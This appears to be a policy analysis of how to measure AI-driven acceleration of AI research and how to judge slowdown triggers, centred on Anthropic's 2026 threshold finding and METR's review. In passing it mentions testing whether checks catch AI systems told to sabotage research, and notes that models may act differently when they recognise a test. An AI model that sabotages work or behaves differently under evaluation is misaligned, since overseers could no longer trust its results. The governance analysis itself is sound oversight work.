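Chan and colleagues, in their March 2026 paper on measuring research automation, expect surveys of staff to contain errors in both directions. Staff may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it. They may also leave out work that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. This would make surveys less reliable as automation advances.

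Small surveys are especially easy to influence. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on tools around it, and four said yes. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who would say yes could be anywhere from about 9% to 45%. Employees who own shares and know that a "yes" might stop the company's training runs would have a reason to say "no".

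Experiments are harder to distort than opinions, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes later experiments suggesting that newer models do speed programmers up. But the method has become unreliable. Participants must do some of their work without AI, and those who depend on AI most are the least willing to do that, so the experiments tend to lose the people AI helps most.

Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding much, and that result could make a good trigger. Such experiments are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the people are. A company could recruit exceptionally good researchers for the comparison and conclude that people were still needed.

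### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's automation index measures how far AI has automated work at the company, rather than what a model could do. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how the company does these tasks, and a separate Claude system graded how far AI had automated them.

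By this measure, the share of work that Claude led while people only supervised rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

The growth is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure depends on how Claude grades Claude's contribution. A new version of the grader could change the index even if nobody worked any differently. So could a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and AI leads 26 of them. Because AI is cheap, the company adds 50 routine checks that it would previously have skipped, and AI leads them all. AI's share rises from 26% to 51% (76 of 150 tasks), although it does no more of the original work.

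A company could lower the measured share of research that is automated by making an employee approve one step in the middle of each task, so that the grader counts the work as collaboration. An outside evaluator could catch some of this by regrading a random sample from the original logs. The pledge could also freeze the list of tasks when the company signs, though it would gradually go out of date.

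OpenAI counts how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, total agent hours had been lower than total human hours. But as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full day to the count, and an agent that becomes twice as fast adds half as much for the same work.

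OpenAI's other figures suggest that people were still doing a lot of the work. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents produced was high-level planning.

### Spending, staff time and permissions

Chan and colleagues' March paper proposes 14 measures, several of which use records that a company already has or could easily start keeping. This table lists six of them, along with factors other than research automation that could change each one.

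| Measure | Sign of more automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share: computing costs as a percentage of research spending | It rises | More expensive chips |
| Researchers' time, tracked by software | Less coding and experimenting, more instructing AI and checking its work | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Less funding or a change of strategy |
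| Use of computing power | More goes to running models inside the company | More use of AI in other departments |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations with few changes | Easier decisions |
| Permission lists: what AI may do without human approval | AI may take more important actions | A more relaxed attitude to risk |

The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 80%. If it replaces half the researchers with AI that costs $1 billion to run, the share rises to 90%. If instead the price of computing doubles, the share rises to 89% without any automation. The company could also lower its share by charging some of the computing to its product budget.

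Staff numbers could be misleading in the other direction. As AI takes over more tasks, people may become more valuable because the tasks left to them limit how fast the rest can proceed. A company might therefore hire more researchers until shortly before it needed almost none. Time tracking would show the change in their work sooner, but it misses thinking that researchers do away from their computers, and they may object to software that monitors their screens.

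Permission lists seem the most practical of these measures for a pledge. An evaluator can check whether AI may start a large training run without a person's approval, and doesn't need to estimate anything. A company could keep a formal approval step that staff click through without reading, but two of the paper's other measures would help expose this: the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects after review, and how often the company's checks catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research.

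The paper recommends using several measures together because none is reliable alone. It also suggests sharing the most sensitive results only with auditors or governments. That would make companies more willing to report, though the public would have to trust whoever saw the results.

### The rate of progress

A pledge could be triggered by how fast AI improves, regardless of who does the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so a company that set its threshold at 2 could be well short of it or far past it on the same evidence. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

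The result also depends on which curve you fit to the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores as a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This combination of a jump and moderate acceleration fits the data quite well, though METR had argued against a jump alone. A trigger set at double the old rate might be met using METR's curve but not dprkay's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven kinds of curve, from a straight line to an exponential. A pledge would have to name its curve in advance, or the company could choose whichever one kept it below the threshold.

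### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss shows how badly it does:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If a model gave the right token a 50% chance every time, its loss would be 0.69. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. In this example the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

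OpenAI has recorded the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. In Cotra and Denain (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to these results. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

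This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss would have missed nearly all the progress in that time.

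In 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but two broader capability indexes show no matching break. As a possible explanation, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

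Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 1.0 and 1.25, so the second model looks worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this problem, but companies would still need to use the same test text.

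OpenAI's Pachocki nevertheless proposed building pledges on this measure. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A level of loss is much more convenient than a rate of progress, because a lab knows it as soon as pretraining ends and can often forecast it beforehand.

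Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. A company held back in pretraining would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also spend the time finding better training methods.

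A company could cheat more directly by leaving out training data that resembles the test. If the test consists of computer code, the company could leave some code out of pretraining and add it back later. An auditor could make this harder by keeping a secret test set that covers many subjects.

### Why training compute is a poor guide

Laws often use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a stand-in for its ability, because a company can count operations before anyone tests the model. Kaplan argues that this measure has become misleading. In recent years, better algorithms have improved capabilities more than extra computing has. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a trigger set at 10^26 operations would have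 missed some of the strongest models in the world.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less protective every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's June proposal. However, Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting a company's total research computing can make sense even though the size of one training run reveals little about the model.

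### Working out the cause

Chan and colleagues warn that measures of efficiency can't separate the effect of automation from the effects of bigger training runs, better data and good human ideas. A company can measure its actual progress but not the progress it would have made without AI.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, or roughly 2^0.8, where 2 is the assumed overall speed-up. If the true overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, the same calculation would give about 1.2 or 2.4 times.

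There are other explanations of the recent figures. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Few people credited AI agents for that, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's similar speedup in late 2025 might be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

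The break in OpenAI's loss record may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released two years' worth of human research improvements at once, with unused computing power to apply them. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

Anthropic attributed an earlier acceleration in its models' scores to human research advances, according to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

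A measure of automated tasks would not capture speedups that come from AI systems writing training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs. If AI systems write much of the next generation's training data, they could speed up progress a great deal without taking over any researcher's job.

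The cause of a speedup matters because a backlog of human ideas runs out, while a feedback loop might not. A company that wanted to keep going could always say it was clearing a backlog. Under Forethought's rule, a company should pause if the pace doubles and nobody knows why. It would sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but it couldn't use uncertainty about the cause to avoid its pledge.

### Measuring too late

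A company can measure the rate of AI progress only after some of that progress has happened. Suppose AI suddenly starts to improve twice as fast, and the company needs six months of data to be sure. By the time the trigger is met, AI will have made as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old rate. If the pace keeps doubling every six months while the company collects its data, AI will have made about 17 months' worth.

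Six months also gives very little data. A company that finishes a frontier model every three months would have only two new points on its graph. The company could react sooner by using a lower threshold. If the pace of progress suddenly doubled, a six-month running average would reach 1.5 times the old pace after three months, when the company had made only as much progress as it used to make in six. But random variation is more likely to cause a false alarm at a threshold of 1.5 than at 2.

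The delay is longer than these figures, because a new model's scores reflect the research that went into building it, some of which was done with help from older, weaker AI. The new model's own contribution to research will show up only in its successors' scores. A test of what the model can do, like the first of OpenAI's two Critical conditions, can give an earlier warning.

### Ability without use

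A capable model doesn't speed up research if the company barely uses it, perhaps because the company lacks computing power or its staff can't check the work fast enough. Human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web. Models can also fail at the part of the work that holds up the rest. Chan and colleagues note in their September paper that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

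A trigger based on use avoids slowing a company for abilities it hasn't exploited, but the company controls how it uses its models and what it records. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August show how easily work can move to other models. In one week, the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. If a pledge had relied on a measure of only the research that used Astra, that measure would have shown a big slowdown while total computing use hardly changed.

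Outsiders usually can't see any of this. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They want policymakers to consider requiring standardized reports on the extent of automation and the pace of progress. Without a common standard, a company could switch between reporting agent hours and the share of tasks automated, depending on which made its research look less automated.

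A trigger could combine several imperfect measures. Suppose each of three measures gives a false alarm 10% of the time but detects a real crossing of the threshold 70% of the time. If the company must slow down when at least two indicate a crossing, false alarms drop to 2.8% and detection rises to 78%. These figures hold only if the measures' errors are independent. Two indexes built from the same tests would often be wrong at the same time, so it would be better to combine, for example, an outside test of ability, an audited permission list and a regraded sample of the company's work.

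## How Anthropic judged that its threshold had been met in 2026

Anthropic had to apply its own research threshold in 2026, using measures much like these. In August it reported that it had not met the threshold. METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining the company's evidence, and on November 10 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold.

### A threshold that was one week old

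Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic had last reworded the threshold on July 8, when it ruled out steady or slowing progress.

Anthropic made that change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Its April rewording made clear that the threshold referred to overall progress. Anthropic described that rewording as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant all along. Both revisions made the threshold harder to meet, at least if the February version is read as being about productivity.

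The current baseline is also demanding because it includes Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Suppose its models normally gained 10 points a year on some index, but a run of good human ideas once raised this to 15 points across three generations of models. The pace would then have to reach 30 points a year, rather than the 20 that would double the normal rate. So whoever decides when AI began to contribute significantly also helps set the threshold. This could matter in practice, because Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its speedup in 2025 came from something other than AI. If that speedup lasted for three generations, Anthropic could argue that the threshold is double the faster pace.

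Two other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to meet. AI only has to be a *plausible* cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. The company relied on the "observe or expect" wording in November.

The July change probably didn't affect the outcome, since Anthropic's overall pace did rise in 2026. But the company had also recently rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. As with the July change, it had a reason, which was to track the threat more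 closely. Still, a company that rewrites a rule shortly before applying it invites suspicion, which it can easily address by publishing the result under both the old and new wording.

### What Anthropic concluded in August

In its August report, Anthropic concluded that automated research posed a low risk of catastrophe and that its threshold had not been met. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing, though something else had probably started it.

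One weakness was that the company's clearest tests of research ability could no longer measure improvement, because models already scored close to the maximum. A model's failure on a hard test gives some reassurance, but once models pass every available test, the company has to rely on its staff's judgment and on trends.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including its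 own tests of the model.

METR had recommended that Anthropic look for leading indicators, which would show acceleration earlier, and by August the company was citing some that pointed to a speedup of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the unredacted report, which some employees could read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

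METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It thought Anthropic would have told readers more by calling this roughly two than by calling it less than two. That seems right, because the public statement matched the central estimate but left out the most important fact for a pledge with a numerical threshold, which is that Anthropic itself thought the speedup could easily be two or more.

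Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing as much as it did. Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of these reports, but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's 186-page report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

### What METR could see

METR published two documents on November 5. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research, and the other assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on them at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

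The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. They neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. Their agreement allowed METR to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether the removal mattered to a finding. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Its concern about helping other developers is reasonable for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the evidence also protects its trade secrets. METR did not endorse this reasoning. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to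 rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions therefore left outsiders with an independent opinion but few ways to check it. That is still much better than having only the company's opinion. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how differently the public and private reports described the same estimate.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025. The table shows the result alongside other estimates of the speedup, including two that Mowshowitz cites from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

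| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

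The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR team settled on about two, partly because of evidence that METR could not publish.

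METR also had to work out why progress had sped up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI, so METR could only guess at the share.

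In informal polls on Slack, where employees voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that it could nevertheless be consistent with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The argument goes roughly like this:

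1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of the usual threefold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. If both matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes about nine times the labor (3²), because the supply of computing power has not sped up.
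3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Cotra's own range for the second step is four to nine times the labor, and the estimate after the third step is very roughly ten times. The close match with the emoji polls may be luck, since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. But if the reasoning is approximately right, a company whose progress has doubled has already automated far more than the doubling suggests. Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

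### Where METR and Anthropic differed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning that a company should reach while the risk is still low.

According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. They mainly disagreed about how firmly Anthropic should have said so. Even with the company's private data, they could not settle whether the speedup, at about 1.97, was above or below 2.

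But the policy did not require Anthropic to wait until it observed a doubling. If its central estimate was just below two in July and it expected AI to help more with each new model, it could have declared the threshold met in August based on that expectation. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high counts against this. The policy does not specify how confident the company must be in an expectation or how far ahead it should look.

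METR published its review 16 weeks after the date it examined. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. A review like this can show whether a company reported honestly, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether the company should slow down.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. It filed a prospectus on October 26 and amended it twice, as Zinner recounts.

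| Date | Document | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
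| November 10 | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The November 2 admission deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic noted that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. A company that can recognize an acceleration only afterward can't reliably follow a rule that requires it to act when the acceleration begins.

Anthropic said it based its November 10 finding on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of its current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR's two documents appeared between the amendments and may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic had long had the underlying data. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that AI was speeding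 up research but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Relying on a forecast is sensible because it is the main way around the delay in the data, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it had to leave out, so the public can't see the evidence that matters most to the finding. Anthropic could let others check such a finding later by giving its forecast to an outside evaluator, who would publish it once the models were no longer secret. This would discourage a company from making up a convenient forecast in either direction.

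### Why a model can fall short when the company does not

Anthropic issued the Mythos 5.2 card and the second amendment only a day apart, and they appear to contradict each other only because they cover different things. In the card, Anthropic assessed one finished model, which did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff. In the amendment, it assessed the company's direction, including models it had not yet finished.

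As an invented example, suppose progress has been 1.8 times the baseline up to the current model, and Anthropic expects its next two models to raise that to 2.3. Anthropic can consistently say that the current model has not doubled the pace of progress and that the threshold has been met, because an expected doubling is enough to meet it.

This causes a practical problem for outside review, which Anthropic's policy requires only once a *model* has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic judges that each new model falls slightly short, the requirement may never take effect, even if the company as a whole has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could order a review anyway, but it had not asked for one when the August report came out. METR's reviews took place because Anthropic chose to allow them.

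Anthropic could fix this by treating its newest model as having crossed the threshold whenever the company has. It would be hard to argue that the model played no part in the acceleration.

### What the finding changed

The finding triggered the safeguards and public reporting that Anthropic's policy requires at this threshold. On November 10 the company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news page or policy page.

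The policy did not clearly require Anthropic to announce that it had met the threshold. Anthropic has to discuss its thresholds in a risk report every three to six months, so the next report is due by about mid-February 2027. Without the share sale, the public might not have learned of the finding until then. A pledge that others are supposed to rely on should require the company to announce within days that it has met the threshold.

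The finding did not automatically trigger a slowdown. It may have met one condition of the rule requiring Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead, but OpenAI was so close behind that Anthropic could hardly claim one.

Anthropic announced a slowdown twenty days later, when it delayed its next pretraining run and began its 14-day waiting period. Since September, Amodei had been giving AI's contribution to AI research as a reason to slow down, but Anthropic presented the delay as time to improve security and alignment. Its policy did not require the delay and would have allowed it even if the threshold had been years away. The best-documented use of a research trigger so far therefore led to a finding and some safeguards, while the slowdown depended on a separate decision by the company's leaders.

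### What a statement to investors is worth

A company has to be more careful in a prospectus than in a blog post. The original filing was marked incomplete and subject to change, and Anthropic could not sell shares until the registration took effect. The shares were trading by late November, so buyers could sue over anything misleading in the final version.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and this misleads a reasonable investor. A finding based on expected future models is an opinion of this kind, so Anthropic presumably has internal forecasts that support it.

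Investors can also sue companies for describing something as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet over a privacy flaw at Google. This may explain why Anthropic first wrote that it might miss an acceleration and a week later that it had missed one, in which case securities law prompted a more candid statement than the company's safety policy had.

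A prospectus creates different incentives from a safety report, though. A company that would have to pause at a threshold is under pressure to find that it has not reached it. Anthropic had no such duty, and it was selling shares in a business that, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, depends on AI improving AI. Telling investors that progress had doubled, or soon would, might even have helped the sale. The finding is therefore weak evidence that a company would be equally frank if it then had to stop its most important training run.

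Securities law protects people who buy shares, but only from being misled. A shareholder might sue if Anthropic had no real basis for its finding, but not simply because it kept training afterward. Shareholders couldn't easily force a slowdown by voting either, because the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

The statement could still be useful in a later dispute. If Anthropic rewords the threshold again and concludes that the new version hasn't been met, it will have to explain the change to investors who bought shares after being told that the threshold had been met.

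## Who could settle a dispute over the trigger

METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's research threshold by July 2026, and Anthropic thought they had not. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement. METR could publish its opinion, but only Anthropic's had any effect under the policy. The lack of an arbiter did little harm, because the threshold didn't require Anthropic to slow down. If it had required a pause, Anthropic would have been deciding whether to stop its own most important work.

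A pledge could give the decision to one of six kinds of judge. The table describes how each works now, or how it might work based on the nearest precedent.

| Judge | What it can see | Who appoints and pays it | How fast it can rule | If the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | The company | Days, if it wants to | Only staff, directors or trustees can object |
| Hired outside reviewer | What the company sends it | Usually the company | Two to four months in 2026 | The reviewer publishes its dissent |
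| Embedded evaluators | Roughly what an employee sees | So far, the company chooses them and pays some of them | Perhaps weeks | They publish, but the company can redact evidence or end their access |
| Expert panel | What the contract entitles it to see | The parties to the contract | By any deadline the contract sets | A court can enforce the ruling |
| Government agency | What the law lets it demand | The government, from taxes or fees | Weeks to months | The agency can fine the company or give it orders, and the company can appeal |
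| Court | What each side presents or has to hand over | The state | Weeks for an urgent order, often years for a final judgment | The company can appeal but usually has to obey meanwhile |

Of the bodies that could settle a dispute, those that know the most about a company tend to have the least power over it. So a good arrangement would probably use several of them, with one to find the facts, another to rule and a third to enforce the ruling.

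### The company and its reviewers

A company can judge its own trigger faster and with better information than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose. Amodei has acknowledged the problem with Anthropic's own reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by the blogger Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). GovAI notes that Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of its policy. The reporting channel helps if somebody breaks a clear rule, but much less if the leadership makes an estimate that favors the company.

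An outside reviewer can find weak arguments but depends on what the company sends. For its review of Anthropic's February report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This material was enough to show that the staff survey was poor evidence, but it would not have been enough to measure the pace of research independently.

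The review of that report appeared in May. METR then issued an updated version, anticipating changes to Anthropic's public report, so a reviewer without formal power can still have some influence. But a judge who takes more than two months is too slow for a trigger about rapid progress.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators should be faster because they already have access when a dispute begins. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would watch models during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and use them, and talk directly to employees. Amodei wants them to check that the company keeps its commitments and to report incidents.

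This kind of access is nearly essential for judging whether a research trigger has been met, since most of the evidence is in logs, experiments and unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's internal procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right.

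On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. By October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and holding early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

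EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people and uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can make them redact evidence, as it did with METR's November documents. To address this, a pledge could let the evaluators give the full evidence, in confidence, to whoever makes the final ruling.

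The funding is more awkward. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is funding the evaluation directly while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

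In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass the financial test, because even if Anthropic spent its whole $200 million a year on Accenture, that would be about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. The operational test is harder for Accenture to pass because its programmers use Claude on such a scale.

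In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from the work. METR did contradict Anthropic in public two months later, which suggests that these ties matter less than Gyges feared, but doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

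### What bank supervisors have that evaluators lack

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest national banks. They may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or send them away. The agency can fine a bank or order it to stop an unsafe practice. A senior examiner has to wait a year before taking a job at the bank.

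An AI company's evaluators have no comparable powers. Even strong powers don't guarantee that supervisors will notice a problem. In 2012 the agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and the bank still lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades run from London. Six people at Anthropic could easily miss something too, especially if they rely on staff to tell them where to look.

Unlike bank examiners, who must keep most of their findings secret, METR can publish its conclusions. A judge of a slowdown pledge would need both the examiners' power to get evidence and METR's freedom to make its decisions public.

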